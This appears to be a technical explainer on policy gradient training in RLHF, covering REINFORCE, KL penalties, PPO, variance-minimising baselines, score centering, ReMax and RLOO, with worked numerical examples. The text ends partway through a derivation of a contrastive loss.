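# Baselines, convergence and checkpoint choice in policy gradient training from human feedback

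## How does policy gradient training against a reward model work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses people prefer. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that this network scores highly. The method suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write down, such as a good summary or a helpful answer. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of what developers call post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two other parts: instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of request and answer, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics.

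RLHF usually does its reinforcement learning with a policy gradient method. The model writes responses, each response gets a score, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely. REINFORCE, the basic version, dates from 1992 and takes only a few lines of code. The results depend a good deal on choices that look minor: which number to subtract from the scores, when to stop training, and which saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) to evaluate.

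### Three stages

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model pretrained to predict the next piece of text trains on prompts paired with good responses, typically written by people. In the second stage, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model generates new responses and trains to raise the scores the reward model gives them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way, with about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. The third-stage prompts had no human labels because the reward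 model supplied all the feedback.

The loss function of the reward model explains an oddity of its scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the reward model $r$ trains to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and developers have to choose the zero point themselves. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of the method to language models, rescaled them to mean 0 and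 variance 1 on text from the starting model. A score of 2.0 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same reward model.

### The objective

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model under training is the policy. The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The third stage tries to maximise

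$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The first term is the average score when prompts come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses come from the policy. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It measures this movement by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

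The penalty is there because $r$ is a proxy for human judgement that a network learned from limited data. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for it. It keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style experiments it was also part of the task, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

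How strong is the pull back to the reference policy? The objective has an exact solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it directly, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, but it does show what a given $\beta$ allows. If two responses differ in score by 1, the optimum multiplies the odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.10$ that factor is about 22,000, and at $\beta=0.03$ it is about 300 trillion. Coefficients of this size, which are normal in practice, allow the policy to go a very long way. A run of a few hundred steps probably stops well short of the optimum, in which case the length of training decides how far the policy moves as well as $\beta$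 does.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training. After each batch, a controller raised $\beta$ if the divergence was above the target and lowered it if the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time.

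### The reward of a single response

Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms of the objective fit into one number per response, the KL-shaped reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The average of $R$ over prompts and responses equals $J$. Suppose the reward model scores a response at 2.0, and the policy gives that response about 148 times the probability that the reference policy does, so the log-ratio is 5 nats. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta=0.03$ for summarising Reddit posts and $\beta=0.10$ for a dataset of assistant dialogues. With the smaller coefficient, $R$ is $2.0-0.03\times5=1.85$, and with the larger it is $2.0-0.10\times5=1.5$. The log-ratio can be negative for an individual response, which turns the penalty into a small bonus, but its average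 over the policy's responses is always zero or more.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Training needs $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in weight space along which $J$ rises fastest. This gradient is hard to compute because $\theta$ affects $J$ through sampling. Changing the weights changes which responses the model samples, but a sampled response is discrete, so it has no derivative with respect to the weights.

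Fix one prompt $x$ and treat $R$ for the moment as a plain number attached to each response. The objective is a sum over all possible responses, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

No computer can evaluate this sum. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are $32{,}000^{50}$ responses of length 50 alone. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting gives

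$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The intractable sum has become an average over the policy's own responses, and a sample can estimate an average. With $B$ prompts $x_i$ and one response $y_i$ to each, the REINFORCE estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}R(x_i,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

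The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ points towards weights that make response $y_i$ more probable. The size of the reward determines how far the weights move, and its sign determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The reward model only has to return a number, because no gradient passes through it.

The KL term in $R$ contains $\theta$, so the product rule adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. That expectation equals $\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The software can therefore treat the penalty as part of a fixed score and ignore its derivative. Lambert works through the same identity token by token.

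An example with two possible responses shows that the gradient estimate is right on average but can have the wrong sign on a single draw. Let a single weight $\theta$ set the probability of response A to $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and that of response B to $1-p$. Suppose $p=0.25$, with rewards of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p=0.75$, and that of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p=-0.25$. A draw of A therefore gives the estimate $1.5\times0.75=1.125$, and a draw of B gives $0.5\times(-0.25)=-0.125$. The average, weighted by probability, is $0.25\times1.125-0.75\times0.125=0.1875$, which is the true gradient. But three draws in four are B, and each of those updates makes B more probable even though it is the worse response. This happens because B's reward is positive, which depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

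### One training step

A run repeats the same cycle several hundred times or more. The figures here come from summarisation runs in which Ahmadian and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from the dataset, in this case Reddit posts.
2. The policy generates a response to each prompt, token by token and with some randomness, up to a length limit. The batches held 512 responses.
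3. The reward model reads each prompt with its response and returns $r$. The reference policy computes the log-probability of the same text, and the trainer combines the two into $R$. A response that runs into the length limit needs special treatment, because reward models give unpredictable scores to text that breaks off. Lambert advises scoring only responses that reach a proper end and giving the others a fixed penalty.
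4. The trainer subtracts a baseline from each reward, a number chosen without looking at the response in question, to make the gradient estimate less noisy. The result is the advantage. Williams's original rule of 1992 already included such an offset.
5. The trainer multiplies the log-probability of each response by its advantage, averages, and moves the weights a small distance along the gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues took two such steps per batch, on 256 responses each, at a learning rate of one millionth, and ran for 600 steps in all.

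The derivation assumes that the responses are sampled from the current policy, but in practice this is only approximately true. By the second gradient step on a batch, the policy already differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. Large systems also use different software to generate text and to compute gradients, and the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. Lambert considers small departures from the assumption unavoidable, and developers of large systems often reweight the samples to correct for them.

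### One action or many

Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards, and a response fits this description in two ways. In the one-action view, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, after which the episode ends. A one-step problem like this is called a bandit. In the per-token view, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far.

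Both views describe the same model, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ of $T$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. What separates the views is how they hand out credit. In the one-action view every token in the response gets the same weight, $R(x,y)$. In the per-token view a token gets credit only for rewards that arrive from that point on, on the reasonable ground that it cannot have influenced anything earlier.

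Crediting each token only with the rewards that arrive with it or later makes little difference when the score comes from a reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI study that applied RLHF to Reddit posts, treats every token as a time step, but its reward model scores only complete summaries. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement as the usual one: the score arrives with the last token, and the other tokens receive only the KL penalty. Rewards are also not discounted, so every token is credited with the full score, however early it comes.

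Suppose the response with score 2.0 in the earlier example has 50 tokens, each contributing 0.1 nats to the log-ratio of 5, and $\beta=0.10$. In the one-action view, every token has a weight of 1.5. In the per-token view, the first token has a weight of 1.5, the twenty-sixth 1.75, and the last 1.99, because each token's weight excludes the penalties on earlier tokens. The expected gradient is the same in both views. The earlier penalties are already fixed when the model picks the next token, so their contribution to the gradient averages to zero by the same identity that removed the derivative of the KL term.

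Ahmadian and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the states between the prompt and the final token are unnecessary. In a game or in robotics, the environment responds to each action in ways the agent cannot foresee, but in text generation the next state is just the existing text plus one token. Because the environment adds no randomness and gives no genuine reward before the final token, the problem reduces to a single choice of the whole response. This argument holds as long as the reward comes only at the end. It would be weaker for a reward model that graded intermediate steps, and it is also weaker for models that call tools or browse the web partway through a task, where, as Lambert notes, the model does make a series of separate decisions.

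### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, takes the per-token view and builds on it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. A second trainable network, the value network $V$, looks at each partial response $s_t$ and predicts the reward still to come. With $R_t$ for the reward at token $t$, the prediction error is $\delta_t=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, and the advantage of the token is $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$ At $\lambda=1$ this sum reduces to the reward that actually followed minus the prediction, which is noisy but free of any bias from errors in $V$. At $\lambda=0$ it trusts the value network's next prediction completely, which is less noisy and can be wrong in a systematic way. PPO also takes several gradient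 steps on each batch, and so it tracks the probability ratio $\rho_t$ between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where clipping replaces a ratio outside the interval by the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops pushing the weights once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates, a figure that a collapse on one task dragged down. For summarising Reddit posts, *REBEL* (2024) lists settings typical of language models: $\lambda=0.95$,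 $\epsilon=0.2$, $\beta=0.05$ and four passes over each batch. All this takes memory. PPO has to hold the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network at once, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* the policy, the reward model and the value network were all the same size. REINFORCE does without the value network, and whether language models need the rest of PPO's machinery is a matter of dispute.

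## Why subtract a baseline from the reward?

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average REINFORCE gradient estimate, but a good baseline removes most of the error in individual estimates.

Take a prompt with two possible responses. A has a reward of 10 and B a reward of 9, and the policy already gives A, the better one, a probability of $p=0.9$. As in the earlier two-response example, a single weight (a logit) sets $p$, so the derivative of the log-probability is $1-p=0.1$ for A and $-p=-0.9$ for B. The true gradient is

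$$0.9\times10\times0.1+0.1\times9\times(-0.9)=0.90-0.81=0.09.$$

Without a baseline, drawing A gives the estimate $10\times0.1=1.0$, which is eleven times too large. Drawing B gives $9\times(-0.9)=-8.1$, which is ninety times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign. These updates mostly cancel, but only over many draws, and the policy learns only from the small remainder.

Subtracting 9.1 from both rewards gives A an advantage of 0.9 and B an advantage of $-0.1$. The gradient estimate is then $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for A and $-0.1\times(-0.9)=0.09$ for B, so every draw now equals the true gradient.

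### The average does not change

Fix a prompt $x$ and write $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the log-probability gradient of response $y$. Replacing $R$ by $R-b$ adds the term $-\mathbb{E}[b\,s(y)]$ to the expected gradient. If $b$ is the same number whichever response the policy produces, it comes out of the sum. The rest is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero, as it was for the derivative of the KL term:

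$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,s(y)\big]=\sum_y b\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

Subtracting the same baseline from every response's reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline can also be random, as long as it is independent of $y$ given the prompt, because then $\mathbb{E}[b\,s(y)]=\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]=0$. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) made this independence part of the definition of REINFORCE. This condition allows the baseline to depend on the prompt, earlier batches or other responses to the same prompt.

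If the baseline is a function $b(y)$ of the sampled response, it can't be taken out of the sum, and the proof fails. The remaining term, $\sum_y b(y)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is generally not zero. The update then raises the average of $R(x,y)-b(y)$, so the trainer has in effect changed the reward. Suppose the baseline in the example is 10 when the policy draws A and 8 when it draws B. The advantages are 0 and 1, the expected update is $0.1\times1\times(-0.9)=-0.09$, and training now favours the worse response. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns more generally that a baseline that breaks the condition biases the gradient and can lead the policy to a worse end point.

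A baseline that depends on the response it is subtracted from is sometimes harmless. For example, the mean reward of a group of $G$ responses includes the reward of each response it is subtracted from. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that using this mean as the baseline only multiplies the gradient estimate by $(G-1)/G$, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset.

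### The noise is a quadratic in the baseline

The estimate from one response is $(R-b)\,s$. A natural measure of its noise is the variance, added up over all components of the gradient. Variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and the mean is $\nabla_\theta J$ for every valid $b$, so

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(b)&=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2\\&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\|s\|^2\big]-2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\|s\|^2\big]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

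As a function of $b$ this is an upward-opening parabola. Setting its derivative to zero gives the baseline with the least variance,

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]},$$

and completing the square gives the exact cost of any other choice:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b)-\mathrm{Var}(b^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2.$$

The optimal baseline is an average of the rewards, with each response weighted by its probability times its squared gradient norm. A response with a large gradient changes the model's parameters more, so an error in its advantage distorts the update more.

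In the example, the squared norms are 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, and their average is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$. The optimal baseline is $(0.9\times0.01\times10+0.1\times0.81\times9)/0.09=9.1$. It is close to B's reward, even though B is rare, because B's gradient is nine times as long as A's.

| Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1.00 | −8.10 | 0.09 | 7.45 |
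| 9.9 (expected reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 9.1 (optimal) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 9.90 | 0.09 | 10.69 |

Averaging over $N$ independent draws divides the variance by $N$. The typical error falls to the size of the gradient after about 920 draws with no baseline, and after about 7 with the expected reward as baseline. The last row shows that a bad baseline can be worse than none, although the gradient estimate is still unbiased.

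The variance can be exactly zero in this example only because a single baseline can make two one-dimensional estimates equal. A language model has billions of weights and a vast number of possible responses, so some variance remains whatever the baseline.

### Why the expected reward is the usual choice

Researchers used the expected reward as a baseline before they had a theory of which baseline was best. In 1984 Sutton compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones, and Williams's definition of REINFORCE covers this method. The O in the name stands for "offset" and refers to subtracting the baseline from the reward. Williams acknowledged that the unbiasedness theorem holds for every valid baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Researchers favored an adaptive baseline because it often made learning much faster in experiments.

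In 1990, Dayan worked out the baseline that minimises variance when there are two actions. It weights each reward by the probability of the other action, which in the example gives $0.1\times10+0.9\times9=9.1$. It did better than the mean reward in Dayan's simulations, but Williams thought the improvement was slight and the baseline was harder to estimate. Weaver and Tao proved the formula for the optimal constant baseline in 2001, in a paper now online as *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

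Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, connected baselines to an older statistical technique, the control variate. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, a statistician subtracts a second quantity that fluctuates along with it and whose average is already known. In policy gradients the second quantity is $b\,s(y)$, whose average is zero. They derived the excess-variance formula above for a more general class of problems and used it to measure how far the popular choice falls short. For the expected reward, the excess is

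$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\|s\|^2\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

The expected reward is therefore the optimal baseline when reward and squared gradient norm are uncorrelated. In the example, this is true at $p=0.5$, where both responses have the same gradient norm and both baselines equal 9.5. At $p=0.9$ the covariance is $-0.072$, and the formula gives $0.072^2/0.09=0.0576$, as in the table.

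The main obstacle to using $b^*$ is the extra computation. Ordinary training computes one gradient for a whole batch, but $b^*$ requires the norm of each response's own gradient, which takes a separate backward pass through the model for each response. The expected reward requires only the rewards, which the trainer already has. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give this reason for using the expected reward in *From Outcomes to Actions*, and add that it is close to optimal when reward and gradient norm are only loosely correlated.

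Small errors in the baseline also matter little, because the excess variance grows with the square of the distance from $b^*$. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song et al., 2026) calculates that a baseline with a relative error of 10% keeps about 99% of the variance reduction. The paper studies distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, but the algebra is the same. In the example, a baseline of 9.9 is about 9% above the optimum and removes 99.2% of the variance.

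Trainers also have to estimate the expected reward, which adds some noise. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) bounds the gradient variance by the mean squared error of the estimated baseline. Han and Hu give the exact added variance for a group of responses to one prompt, which shrinks roughly with the square of the group size. With four responses in the example, the variance of the averaged gradient is 0.0144 if the trainer knows the expected reward and 0.0158 if each response's baseline is the mean reward of the other three.

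It is less certain whether the expected reward is close to the optimal baseline for language models. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) noted that this popular baseline is not optimal, and *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derived the gradient-weighted baseline for a reward that includes the KL penalty. Han and Hu argue that the gap may be large. The squared gradient norm grows with response length, and longer responses tend to get higher rewards, so they expect the best baseline to lie above the mean. The example shows an effect that pushes it below the mean. Once a policy prefers good responses, bad ones are rare, and rare responses have large gradients. Which effect is stronger probably varies by prompt and stage of training.

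Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found a substitute for the gradient norm that uses only the probabilities the model has already computed. For a token with probability $\pi(y_t)$, it is $1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. For the two responses in the example, treated as single tokens, this gives 0.02 and 1.62, the same 1-to-81 ratio as the true squared norms. On reasoning tasks with checkable answers, their method with groups of 4 responses performed as well as groups of 32. However, their baseline also changes from token to token, so the result does not show how much the gradient weighting contributes by itself.

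### Reward models have an arbitrary zero

Everything so far applies to any reward, but baselines matter more with reward models because preference training fixes only the differences between their scores. Suppose a second reward model gives the same score differences as the first, but scores A and B at 100 and 99. The true gradient is still 0.09, but without a baseline the variance rises from 7.45 to about 884. With a third model that scores them at 1 and 0, the variance is 0.0009. All three models contain the same information about human preferences, yet the arbitrary constant added to the scores makes the variance nearly a million times larger for the second model than for the third.

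With the expected reward as baseline, the variance is 0.0576 in all three cases, because the baseline moves with the scores. For the model with scores of 1 and 0, this is worse than having no baseline, because a baseline of zero is very close to that model's optimum of 0.1. Subtracting the expected reward ensures that the noise does not depend on the offset, but it does not always reduce the noise.

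Shifting all the scores by one constant before training, as the InstructGPT team did, is only a partial fix. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the offset can differ from prompt to prompt. The preference loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the reward model leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses unchanged. A reward model could score every answer to a cooking question near 8 and every answer to a legal question near −3, and this difference could not be detected from the comparisons. (A reward model trained on numerical ratings is different, because its loss ties the level of the scores to the ratings.) A baseline computed separately for each prompt removes such offsets. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows this for the mean reward of a group of responses to one prompt. Since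 $c(x)$ appears in every reward and in the mean, subtracting the mean cancels it.

### When the sampled responses come from a slightly different policy

The unbiasedness proof assumes that $s(y)$ averages to zero over the responses the trainer receives. The mismatch between the generation and training software slightly violates this assumption, so the baseline affects the average update as well as the noise.

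Suppose the generating software gives A a probability of 0.89 in the example, while the training software gives it 0.90. The average of $s$ is then $0.89\times0.1-0.11\times0.9=-0.01$. With no baseline, the expected update is $0.89\times10\times0.1-0.11\times9\times0.9=-0.001$, so a mismatch of one percentage point nearly eliminates the update and reverses its sign. With a baseline of 9.9, the expected update is 0.098, close to the true 0.09. The expected update is the covariance of the reward and $s$ over the generated responses, plus the average of $s$ times the average advantage. The covariance is 0.0979 here whatever the baseline, while the second term is −0.0989 with no baseline and 0.0001 with a baseline of 9.9. A small mismatch therefore causes a large bias when the rewards have a large offset that no baseline removes.

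In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) call the product of the two averages "drift". It pulls the trained policy towards the policy that generated the text, regardless of which responses were good. Since the generator receives the new weights after each step, the error can build up. They tested this by slightly perturbing the generator's weights while training a small model on arithmetic puzzles, which have checkable answers. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable when they subtracted the group mean.

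Their remedy is score centering, where "score" is the statistical term for $s$, not the output of a reward model. At each token, they subtract from $s$ its average over the tokens the generator could have produced. This changes the vector that the reward multiplies, whereas a baseline changes the reward itself. In the example, score centering removes the drift, bringing the expected update to 0.098 without a baseline, but the variance remains about 8.1. On mathematics problems, again with checkable answers, it matched or beat the usual corrections when the generator ran at heavily reduced numerical precision. When the reduction was mild, uncorrected training was also stable.

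In October 2026 Han and Hu explained how baselines and score centering are related. When the two policies agree, the score $s$ averages to zero, so the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward $R$ and $s$. Estimating a covariance requires centring only one of the two variables. A group-mean baseline centres $R$ with an average from the sample, and score centering centres $s$ with its exact average.

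Importance sampling is the standard correction when one policy generates the responses and another is trained. It multiplies each response's contribution by $w$, the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the generator. With the exact ratio, $w\,s$ averages to zero, but $w$ can become enormous for a long response, so trainers usually cap or clip it. With a modified ratio $f(w)$, the average of $f(w)\,s$ is no longer zero, and adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. Han and Hu propose estimating the covariance of $R$ and $f(w)\,s$ instead, which stays the same when a constant is added to every reward.

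Whether subtracting the group-mean reward is enough depends on how the trainer applies the ratio. With one ratio for the whole response, it is enough, and adding score centering changes nothing. With a separate clipped ratio for each token, as in PPO-style methods, subtracting the group mean generally leaves a bias. The average of $f(w)\,s$ differs from one partial response to the next, so its total differs between responses, and subtracting a single number from the rewards cannot cancel that difference. Han and Hu recommend adding score centering when the ratios are per-token.

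Score centering also works with a single response per prompt, where there is no group to average over. Any constant baseline is then unbiased, but it gives lower variance than the group mean only if it is close to $b^*$. The optimal baseline $b^*$ differs between prompts, and estimating it takes several responses to each.

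## Which baselines are used for language models, and how do they differ?

Most baselines for language models estimate the expected reward for a prompt. They differ in which rewards they average, how many extra responses or networks they need, and whether the trainer also rescales the advantages. To compare them, suppose the policy generates four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. The examples leave out the KL penalty unless stated otherwise.

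### A moving average of past rewards

The cheapest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in the run,

$$b=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}R(x_s,y_s),$$

where $S$ counts the earlier prompts and responses. Ahmadian and colleagues used it for their plain REINFORCE runs. It needs no extra responses and no extra network. It also adds no bias, because the earlier rewards do not depend on which response the policy samples next.

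Its weakness is that it is the same for every prompt. If the average is 0, all four responses in the example have positive advantages, and the trainer makes even the worst one more likely. If the average is 8, all four have negative advantages, including the best. The average also lags behind the current mean reward. If the mean reward climbs steadily from 0 to 4 over a run, the average at the end is 2, so a typical response at that point gets an advantage of 2.

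These problems are substantial in practice. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B on assistant dialogues and saw scores range from −14.25 to 7.25 within a single small batch. After a full pass through the prompts, the range was still −8.1 to 7.6. They point out that a request for a short story and a question about a capital city have very different reward distributions. An exponential moving average, which gives older rewards less weight, reduces the lag but does not account for differences between prompts.

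### The reward of the greedy response

ReMax gives each prompt its own baseline at the price of one extra response. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so for given weights it always produces the same response $\bar y$ to a prompt. ReMax scores this response and subtracts the result:

$$A(x,y)=R(x,y)-R(x,\bar y).$$

If the greedy response scores 4, the four advantages in the example are −3, −2, −1 and 2. The trainer makes a sampled response more likely only if it beats the greedy one. *BanditSum* (2018), a method that picks sentences from a document to form a summary, used the same baseline for this reason, under the older name of self-critical training. The baseline adds no bias because the sampled response does not affect the greedy one.

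The greedy reward can differ from the expected reward, which makes the gradient noisier. In the earlier example, response A has a reward of 10 and a probability of 0.9, and B has a reward of 9. The greedy response is A, so the baseline is 10 and the variance is 0.0729, compared with 0.0576 when the baseline is the expected reward and 7.45 with no baseline. But if the rewards are 1 and 0 instead, the greedy baseline still gives a variance of 0.0729, which is 81 times the variance with no baseline.

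Li and colleagues proved that with two responses and positive rewards, the greedy baseline reduces the variance as long as the better response has a probability of at most one half. They acknowledged that it can increase the variance later in training, but noted that the expected reward baseline has the same flaw. The variance also stays bounded, so their convergence result still holds. They also argued that slower learning at that stage is acceptable because training too long against a reward model does harm. This last argument is less convincing, since extra noise does not make the average update smaller.

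In experiments with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, REINFORCE without a baseline had larger gradient norms than ReMax and ended with a lower reward. The experiments used the norm as a stand-in for gradient variance because storing many separate gradients takes too much memory.

ReMax discards the greedy response after scoring it. On four GPUs with Llama 2 7B, each step took 9.2 seconds to generate text and 4.0 seconds to compute gradients. Half of the responses were greedy, so generating them for the baseline took roughly a third of the total time.

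### The mean of the other responses

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this waste by training on every response it generates. It samples $k$ responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The response with reward 6 has a baseline of $(1+2+3)/3=2$ and an advantage of 4. The response with reward 1 has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. The responses with rewards 2 and 3 have advantages of −1.33 and 0. Kool and colleagues proposed the method in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF. The gradient estimate is unbiased because the policy samples the responses independently, so a response has no effect on its own baseline.

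A mean of a few rewards is a noisy estimate. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) notes, for models that receive written criticism and try again, that a baseline of one reward adds the full variance of that reward, while a mean of $N$ rewards adds only $1/N$ of it. For RLOO with $k$ responses per prompt, this makes the variance of the advantage $k/(k-1)$ times the variance of the reward. The factor is 2 with two responses, 1.33 with four and 1.07 with sixteen. But larger groups cover fewer prompts for the same batch size. A batch of 512 responses covers 512 prompts with one response each, but only 128 with four each.

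Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with the moving average by asking GPT-4 how often it preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Task and model | Moving average | RLOO, two responses | RLOO, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.7% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| Assistant dialogues, Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 47.6% | 43.7% |
| Assistant dialogues, Llama 7B | 55.3% | 62.2% | 64.1% |

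RLOO did better in every case, by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. It also trained on two or four responses per prompt instead of one, so the better baseline may account for only part of the gain.

### Two responses make a contrastive loss

With $k=2$, each response is the other's baseline. The advantages are $R_1-R_2$ and $R_2-R_1$, and the gradient estimate becomes

$$\hat g=\tfrac12\,(R_1-R_2)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

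This is also the gradient that results from minimising

$$L=-\tfrac12\,(R_1-R_2)\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

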